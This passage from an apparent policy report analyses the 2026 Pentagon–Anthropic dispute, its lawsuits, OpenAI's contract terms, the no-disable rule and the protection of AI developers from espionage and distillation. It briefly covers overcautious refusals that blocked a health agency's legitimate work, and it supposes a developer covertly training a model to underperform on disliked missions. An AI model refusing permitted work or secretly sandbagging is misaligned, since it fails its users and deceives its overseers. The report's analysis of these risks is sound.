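Michael had worried about dependence on Anthropic since January. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during an operation and the Pentagon had no alternative. He later added that a sole supplier could fall behind its competitors.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on classified networks, and Oracle joined a few hours later. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies already had contracts and others were still finalising the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or how much it would pay. In July the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails.

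Having several suppliers gives an agency a fallback, a stronger position in negotiations and a choice of models for different tasks. If each of two suppliers had a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.25%. But the causes are often related, because two developers may rely on the same cloud company or chips.

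The eight agreements also provide fewer than eight alternative suppliers of models. Several of the companies mainly provide hosting, and Sankar named only four as sources of the models now in use. A choice of models doesn't help if Palantir's Maven platform fails, and a failure would matter more now that Maven has replaced other systems. The War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. To keep that promise, it would need to be able to move its prompts, workflows and data out of Palantir's software as well as switch models inside it.

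Each additional model costs money to host, authorise and test. An agency with 40 workflows and three models has 120 combinations to check, and must repeat many of the checks whenever a model changes. Sankar said users who build applications on Maven choose their own models, which is convenient for them but makes it harder to track which applications depend on which models.

For important work, an agency could use one main model and keep a second from another developer ready. The second model should handle a small share of the real work all the time, because a contract for a model that nobody has installed or tested won't help much in an emergency.

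### People and shared models

Developers' engineers can speed up a replacement because they know how their model differs from the last one. For example, the engineers OpenAI agreed to place inside the military could rewrite prompts and find out why a workflow failed. But they shouldn't judge comparisons between their employer's model and a competitor's. Government staff also need to learn enough from these engineers to manage if they leave.

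Retraining users takes a lot of time at the Pentagon's scale. Maven has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Retraining each of them for two hours would take more than 200,000 working hours, about what 100 people work in a year. The Pentagon could save time by giving most users a short list of changes and reserving longer courses for those who build agents or rely on the model for dangerous work. It already sends trainers to units. In July, members of its GenAI.mil task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

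In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a curriculum to teach national security staff how to use AI and keep them informed about what the newest models can and can't do. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once. This rule forces staff to learn by practice, but it could also encourage the automation bias that worries Kahn, unless the official also asks what they checked.

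Agencies can also learn from one another's replacements. The White House ordered joint exchanges of data and models, which are meant to be accessible from more than one secure network. These would be most useful for replacements if they also held test tasks, prompts and lists of known failures. Some of this material would be sensitive, since a list of a model's failures would help an enemy deceive it.

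Replacing a model takes many experts for a few months and far fewer afterwards. The AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a planned pool of experts from outside government, could supply them. Crowell & Moring expects it to draw on the private sector, so some members may work for companies whose models they would be comparing. The government would have to check for such conflicts and arrange security clearances in advance, because an expert who waits months for a clearance would arrive too late to help.

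## Agreeing on permitted uses and on who controls a deployed model

Before staff come to rely on a model, the agency and the developer have to agree on what the government may do with it and who can stop or change it once it is in service. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one because a company that can switch a model off could use that power to enforce its views on how the government should use it. A developer may forbid a use in its contract but have no technical way to prevent it, as was the case for Anthropic at the Pentagon. Another developer may accept every lawful use and still run the servers, so its staff could halt the work.

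### Four ways to set limits

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses, even lawful ones. It can cover matters that no statute addresses, and the parties can agree on it in weeks. If the government breaks it, the developer can complain, sue or refuse to renew the contract, but it first has to learn of the breach, which is hard on a classified network. The wording is also open to dispute. Suppose a contract forbids "mass surveillance", and an agency buys the location records of every phone in one city and asks a model to look for a suspect. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the agency broke the contract.

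An all-lawful-purposes term lets the government use the model for anything the law allows. This is much simpler for commanders, who have to obey the law anyway and would otherwise need to remember each supplier's restrictions. The drawback is that the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and their answer can change without the developer's agreement.

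Limits built into the model, such as trained refusals and classifiers, work at the moment of use and don't depend on anyone reporting a violation. But they make mistakes, because a model usually can't distinguish a training exercise from a real operation, or a court-approved search from an unapproved one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's legitimate questions until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

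A limit set by statute binds every agency and every supplier, so the government can't escape it by changing vendors. Elected legislators write it in public, and courts can interpret it. But Congress is slow, and a statute is no easier than a contract to enforce against a use that nobody outside the agency knows about.

An agency can combine these options. For example, it could accept an all-lawful-purposes term from every supplier and also ask each for a model that refuses a short list of things the agency never wants done.

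### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using the Claude Gov models in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those two limits were in force.

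In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

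Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, who was there and whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

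Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had barred Claude. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

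Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that it had grown hostile in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

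### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. This is why one court could strike down a supply-chain label while another upheld one.

| | Section 3252 (enacted in 2010) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | On the majority's reading, "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
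| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | 26 March: blocks the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest step | An appeal against the March order had been on hold for the D.C. Circuit's ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

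Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before the ban, but it didn't make the Pentagon use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The D.C. Circuit then left the second designation in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude even though it had lost in San Francisco. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

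In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had retreated from its main technical argument, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relying instead on a loss of trust in the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to everything it did beyond that. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

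The D.C. Circuit took a much broader view of the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever.

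In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a narrower threat.

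The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so the courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest. They do disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that it had punished the company for speaking out. Some evidence supports each finding. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work, and the break came only when it refused the term. But the refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, or why Michael's memorandum dwelt on the company's statements to the press.

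Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

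### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that officials accountable to voters should decide which lawful military operations are acceptable. Voters choose a president, the president and the Senate choose a defence secretary, and Congress makes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a company that can reject a lawful operation has taken a power that belongs to the public, and the next company may have much worse values. The Pentagon adds that other suppliers don't put such conditions on their goods, and that an army couldn't function if the makers of its trucks and radios each kept a list of forbidden missions.

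Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's two limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and Anthropic's staff wouldn't have access to the intelligence needed to decide.

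Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record connect the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and before the ban Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

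Much of this is persuasive as an argument for buying from another company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could block the military's use of Claude during operations. Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude model, or see what the military typed into it. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored questions for risk, but the tool couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the model would have kept running even if a commander had breached them.

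The worry about future versions is better founded. A developer could train the next model to be less helpful with missions it dislikes, and the buyer might not notice. But every developer could do this, including one that has signed an all-lawful-purposes term. The government itself argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that were enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could not buy any frontier model. A more useful response is to test each new version before relying on it. The Pentagon and its cloud companies already did this with Claude, and the government's record includes no explanation of why those tests would have missed a hidden bias.

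The Pentagon's argument also depends heavily on what counts as "lawful". The case for leaving such decisions to elected government is most convincing when Congress has considered the use and courts can review it, and less convincing when the only authority for the use is a secret opinion by the department's own lawyers.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic made a different argument for each of its two limits. On weapons, it said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. A developer is well placed to make this claim because it has watched its model fail in ways a customer may never have seen. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowing how these models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Manufacturers often warn customers against uses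 a product isn't ready for, and a responsible buyer would want that warning.

Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law does not address. In the past, an agency might have been free to collect a great many records about Americans, but it could never have hired enough people to read them all, which protected privacy even where the law did not. A model that can read and connect all those records removes that protection without any change in the law. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

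The argument about reliability supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. If the objection is that Claude makes too many mistakes, the contract could specify a test and lift the limit once a model passes it. The Pentagon could run the test itself, since it knows the battlefield conditions and the developer doesn't. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and a test can't resolve that objection.

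The surveillance argument rests on a real gap, and NSPM-11 did not close it. In the memorandum, the White House told agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the analysis that worries Anthropic may be lawful. It is harder to explain why a company should fill the gap, because Anthropic's limit would have protected Americans only from analysis done with its own model, and the Pentagon could do the same analysis with another company's.

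The limits were also harder to police and narrower than the public argument suggested. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon's honesty or on leaks. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed either of its red lines. The two restrictions would have disappointed anyone who wanted Anthropic to keep its model out of harmful operations in general, but their narrowness also weakens the Pentagon's claim that they put the military at the company's mercy.

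Either side could reasonably have ended the arrangement, since a seller may decline to sell for a purpose it objects to and a buyer may go to a competitor. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Lin confirmed that it was free to do so. Most of the damage came from the government's decision to punish the company as well as stop buying from it.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for use of its models on classified networks as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted all lawful uses, with conditions on weapons and surveillance. The contract required human control of autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy did, and it relied on existing law to limit surveillance. Critics quickly objected that this gave the public little protection beyond what the law already provided. In early March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a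 clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and made clear that it covers personal data bought from commercial sellers.

The amended clause comes close to one of the limits that Anthropic had refused to give up, which suggests that the wording was negotiable and that tone, timing and trust mattered a great deal. But because the clause says "intentional", an agency that picks up many American messages while collecting foreign ones could say that it never meant to watch Americans.

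OpenAI also relied more than Anthropic on technical limits. Under the terms described earlier, it runs its own classifiers and deploys only in the cloud, where it can check whether the Pentagon keeps to the agreement. Anthropic's contract language was stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its model and had fewer means of enforcing the terms. OpenAI's arrangement therefore gives more reason to worry about a company interfering in a military operation, although the Pentagon blacklisted only Anthropic.

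### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also tried to reduce how often the models themselves refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, labelled P00003, in which the Pentagon asked for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February 2026.

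OpenAI and the Pentagon say the signed version didn't contain the phrase. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had rejected the language in an earlier draft and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. A Pentagon official then blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing".

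The documents therefore show what the Pentagon wanted, but not what OpenAI agreed to. The confusion may just be bad record-keeping, but it is still worrying, because if the government's own lawyer can't say for certain which text is in force, an officer in the field is unlikely to know what the contract allows.

An agency can reasonably want fewer refusals. The CDC's trouble with Claude shows how a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct an agency's proper work, and Anthropic promoted Claude Gov partly by saying that it refuses less. But "minimal" is a poor contract term, because a developer could satisfy it by removing every safeguard. The parties would do better to agree on a set of legitimate tasks and the maximum share of them that the model may refuse. They could add a second set of requests that it must always refuse, such as instructions to delete audit records. The agency could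 then test every new version on both sets.

A model's refusals can protect the government as well as restrict it. If a spy or a careless employee asks a military model to do something clearly illegal, most commanders would want it to refuse.

### What the no-disable rule requires

Three months after the ban, the White House responded to the Pentagon's concern about control with a rule covering every supplier. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block the use of a system that national security staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

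The word "capability" makes the rule strict, because a company that promises never to switch off a model, but could do so, still has the capability. But the White House also allows agencies to meet the rule with a contract clause, so a binding promise may be enough. Agencies need to know which reading is right. If a promise is enough, the developer can keep running the model on its own cloud, but otherwise the agency needs a copy that the developer can't reach.

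How easily a supplier can comply depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the model | What the agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| The agency holds a copy on an isolated network | The agency, or whoever runs the site | Approval of each new version before installation |
| A separate cloud company hosts it | The cloud company, and the developer if it has access | Binding terms with both companies, and a spare site |
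| The developer hosts it and runs classifiers | The developer | Approval of classifier changes, and a way to keep working if the developer cuts off service |

The old Claude Gov arrangement did well by this standard, because Lin found that the developer could not disable or change a deployed model. OpenAI's right to update its classifiers is harder to reconcile with the standard. OpenAI and the agency could agree on which updates need approval, and OpenAI could also give the agency a switch that bypasses a faulty classifier and records each use.

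The rule might not forbid usage restrictions, since a restriction written in a contract doesn't disable a system. A government lawyer could reply that a company able to enforce its contract in court can "prevent use of" a system for certain missions. The White House fact sheet supports the narrower reading, because it summarises the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval and doesn't mention preventing use. However, a fact sheet is weak evidence of what a legal text means.

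A strict version of the rule also delays the response to safety problems. If a developer discovers that its model leaks secrets when given a certain phrase, it could withdraw the model from an ordinary customer within the hour. Under the rule, it has to ask the agency first. The agency may have a good reason to refuse, since a flawed system may be better than none in the middle of a battle, but the contract should name someone who has the authority to decide and is available at any hour.

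### Contracts that agencies must end

The White House backed its policy with a duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Many people took this as a response to Anthropic. When the Council on Foreign Relations published Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary, its introduction described the duty as one to drop companies that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology".

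The memorandum's text is less direct. Agencies must judge a company's conduct against the four pillars, none of which mentions "all lawful purposes". A developer could argue that it supports fast adoption, supplies a reliable model, cannot switch it off, and declines only two uses, which it disclosed before anyone signed. An agency could answer that these restrictions are an "unnecessary" barrier to deployment, which it must remove under the adoption pillar. Until an official applies the provision to a particular company, neither side can be sure which reading will prevail, and developers are likely to concede more often than the text requires.

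The power to end a contract is still more proportionate than a supply-chain designation. It lets the government end its own dealings with the company without requiring every contractor to avoid the company, and the agency can grant a waiver for work it can't easily replace. If the Pentagon had only ended its contracts in February, it would have had the freedom it wanted and much less to defend in court.

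Horowitz asks how the United States will benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The government's behaviour suggests that it sees the harm in this. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using the model. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software. The loss was also only partial, because parts of the government kept access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model even though much of the military lost the general-purpose model it had built its work around.

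Trade associations told Lin's court that contracts had ended, partnerships had stalled, and other suppliers among their members feared similar treatment without any finding or hearing. The associations had an interest in saying so. But even companies that still sign contracts may become more cautious about what they tell the government. The government needs developers to report the weaknesses of their own models, and Anthropic got into trouble partly for saying publicly that its model wasn't good enough for a certain job.

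### Autonomous weapons and who draws the line

Once a developer accepts an all-lawful-purposes term, the limits on autonomous weapons come mainly from the Pentagon itself. Its Directive 3000.09, from 2012, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike. The White House ordered an update by 3 September 2026, asking for respect for the chain of command and the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems, but it set no minimum level of human control.

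Horowitz, who worked on such policies at the Pentagon, thought updating the directive made sense because the technology has changed so fast. He also suggested making it easier for the public to understand, and said everything depended on its substance.

A directive is an unreliable basis for a contract, because a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or the developer. If a contract requires human control "where policy requires it", a new directive could immediately remove the requirement. OpenAI said it had dealt with this by tying its contract to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so that later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. Other developers could copy that clause. The Pentagon would then have to follow different versions of its own directive for different models, but this is manageable if the developers sign at about the same time.

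Nguyen thinks the dispute left open the most important question, which is who has the authority to decide which uses are acceptable. The no-disable rule settles the question of control in the government's favour, but not this one. He lists the candidates as the developer, the executive branch with its own reading of "lawful", the courts, and Congress. He prefers Congress, and wants it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute.

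The court cases have not settled whether the Pentagon may use a model for mass surveillance of Americans or to choose targets without human approval. Lin and the D.C. Circuit ruled only on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses. A developer's lawsuit over its own blacklisting is a poor way to settle those questions. The people with the most at stake are those whom the government might watch or attack, and they would rarely learn that a model had been involved. In the meantime the executive branch decides what is lawful, and a developer that disagrees can negotiate, as OpenAI did, or decline the work.

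## Protecting developers from theft and espionage

A foreign government that can't build a frontier model can try to steal one, and the theft is worth more if American soldiers and intelligence analysts use the same model. On 8 December 2026, the NSA said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the "models, research, and people" of American AI companies, as Lotz reported.

### What foreign services want

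Model weights are the most valuable target. A foreign intelligence service that had them could remove the safeguards with further training and look for ways to deceive the copies that American agencies use. Training methods may stay useful longer, because a rival can apply them to its own next model. Employees know those methods and have access to the systems, so a foreign service may try to recruit or blackmail them, or get its own people hired. A rival can also gain a lot without breaking in, by asking a public model millions of questions and training on the answers.

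*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for the field by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. It also describes North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Nextgov/FCW reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs.

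A well-run company can keep out most criminals, but a state can spend a billion dollars on one theft or plant an employee years in advance. The company has no agents abroad to find out who is planning an attack, and it can't threaten attackers with sanctions. It also has too little reason to pay for the best protection. Gekker and colleagues point out that each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

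### The five security levels

The RAND scale that Belfield used comes from the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of the scale's five levels describes the attackers that a developer at that level could expect to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Time to reach it | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No estimate | Strong passwords and prompt software updates |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No estimate | Monitoring across the company and encryption of stored weights |
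| 3 | Moderately sophisticated attackers, such as criminal gangs and some insiders | About 1 year | Fewer copies of the weights and far fewer people with access |
| 4 | Highly sophisticated attackers, including many state operations | 2 to 3 years | Special hardware and tight limits on what can leave the network |
| 5 | States that make the theft a top priority | At least 5 years, with government help | Isolated, guarded sites, thorough vetting and counterintelligence support |

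Gekker and colleagues estimated the times, and they think developers could reach levels 3 and 4 with private money. The typical changes are less settled. Gekker and colleagues want standards that specify what each level requires, and RAND is still working with developers and government experts to define level 5.

Level 3 mainly restricts access to the weights. A researcher who used to copy a model to a convenient machine now has to work through a controlled system that records each request. At level 4, the developer also has to assume that an attacker will get into its network. One defence is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Another is to limit how fast data can leave the network. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but a cap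 of one megabyte a second would stretch this to more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

Level 5 changes where people work and whom the company can hire. The weights stay at an isolated site, and government counterintelligence officers look for spies among the staff and suppliers. The allied partnership Belfield proposed would also need this kind of security.

The timelines are expert judgements, and three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. If the estimates are right, a developer that started in July 2026 would reach level 5 in mid-2031 at the earliest. The best-equipped states would have a chance to steal every model it built before then.

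### The help offered in NSPM-11

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House ordered officials to form security partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026, with the NSA working through its AI Security Center. Officials can choose which of the six listed kinds of help the partnerships include.

The NSA's December statement is the clearest public sign that this work is under way. The agency said it was working with the companies so that "we can collectively defend against that threat". The published quotations don't identify the companies or describe a particular project. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the statement appeared to answer reports that the NSA was considering restrictions on cryptography research, so the agency was also defending its reputation.

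Sharing threat intelligence has produced the most visible results. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint warning about Chinese distillation attacks, and companies could use the warning without giving anything in return. More specific warnings, for example that a foreign service has recruited someone in a particular office, are usually classified. A company needs staff with security clearances to receive them, and officials will want reports of the company's security incidents in exchange.

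The government already had a channel for such reports. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the agency assesses what its partners send in, then may notify victims, share ways to detect an attack, or disrupt the attackers' infrastructure. But *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project. Building a second channel without CISA would be wasteful.

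In a joint attack exercise, government hackers act as a foreign intelligence service and try to break into the company. They know techniques that private testers don't. The company has to reveal where its defences fail, and the agency may reveal some of its secret tools, so they need to agree beforehand on who keeps the records. The published work by CAISI and UK AISI tested the safeguards on models, not the security of the network that holds the weights. Small Wars Journal describes a closer precedent, an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models. The NSA has not announced any attack exercise against a developer's own network under NSPM-11.

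The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles clearances for contractors, and the FBI could help developers vet staff. An ordinary employer checks criminal records and past jobs. A clearance investigation also looks at an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph. The process reduces employees' privacy and takes up the company's time. Before NSPM-11, Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. Gekker and colleagues mention a lighter option, in which the government checks people for links to foreign intelligence without giving them a clearance.

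Shared research is meant for defences that companies can't develop alone. For example, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories could help design a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights. In return, a company might have to share its designs and accept limits on publishing the results. The NSA said in December that it was "advancing research that improves national security", but this might not refer to research to protect the companies.

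Data centres have recently become more attractive targets in times of geopolitical tension, according to Government Executive (2026). A developer could train a model at an Energy Department site, since the department has long experience of guarding nuclear materials and secrets. The developer would have to follow government rules about who may enter and would find it hard to move out later. Gekker and colleagues say the department's early AI partnerships focused on scientific research, though the same buildings and security rules could be adapted for frontier models.

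Technical support is probably the easiest help to extend to AI developers, because the NSA already provides it to defence contractors. Its services include a filter that checks the addresses a company's computers look up and blocks connections to known malicious websites. This lets the filter's operator see some of the company's internet traffic. In October the NSA (2026) also joined CAISI, CISA and others in publishing advice on handling AI security incidents. That advice is for organisations in general and doesn't replace hands-on help for a developer under attack.

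### Distillation attacks

Developers often use distillation to make a cheaper product, training a small model on a large one's answers. In a distillation attack, a rival does this with another company's model, in breach of that company's terms. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so even level 5 security would not stop the attack if the developer still sold answers to the public.

In their September advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that MiniMax switched its questions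 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It also reports that DeepSeek got models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a model trained on the output how to solve a problem as well as what the answer is.

These campaigns are hard for one company to recognise. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the Chinese firms spread their work over many providers "to avoid single-point detection". The firms bought access from the developers, from cloud companies and from resellers that hide the customer's identity.

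Suppose a campaign needs 900,000 answers in a month and uses 900 accounts, 300 with each of three developers. Each account sends 1,000 questions, or about 33 a day, which is normal for a busy programmer, so no developer has a good reason to block any one account. But if the three developers and a reseller compare their records, they might find that all 900 accounts use the same dozen payment cards and are inactive during the same hours.

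OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported distillation attacks early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Security Management reported that in April the White House promised to share information with the companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices. Lawfare found these commitments underwhelming. In September the agencies were still asking model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share more intelligence, and SecureWorld noted that competing AI companies had no established way to share it. The agencies did not say who should convene the companies or what legal protection they would have.

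Banks, energy companies and hospitals share warnings through membership bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. Gekker and colleagues suggest one for AI, and the experts they consulted ranked information sharing second in importance among the priorities considered. A member would report an attack, the centre's staff would remove customer details and trade secrets, and the other members would get a warning they could use. The government could add information that companies can't see, such as who really owns a reseller. The members would need clear rules, because competitors that exchange information about customers may break competition or privacy law.

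Pooled evidence still has limits. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government had directed them. The number of answers taken also doesn't show how much those answers improved the Chinese models.

The agencies advised developers to give suspected attackers slightly worse answers without telling them. This makes sense against a real attacker, who would otherwise open new accounts, but a developer could mistake a heavy legitimate user for an attacker. An agency that runs thousands of test questions on a new model may look much like a distillation campaign. If the developer secretly degraded the answers, the agency would judge the model on false results, and doing so in a fielded system might also break the no-disable rule. Developers and agencies can avoid this by agreeing on a list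 of exempt government accounts.

### The costs of strict security, and some replies

Strict security slows research. Staff wait for permission, can't easily try an idea on the full model, and know less about what their colleagues are doing. Developers can limit the slowdown by keeping the tightest rules for the weights and a few important methods, and not restricting ordinary work.

Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a theft is. Suppose strict security slows a developer by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over foreign rivals. If the security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 40% to 10%, it saves an average of 1.8 months a year, which is more than the delay. If it cuts the chance only from 15% to 10%, it saves 0.3 months, which is less than the delay. Victims keep most attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell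 which case is closer to the truth.

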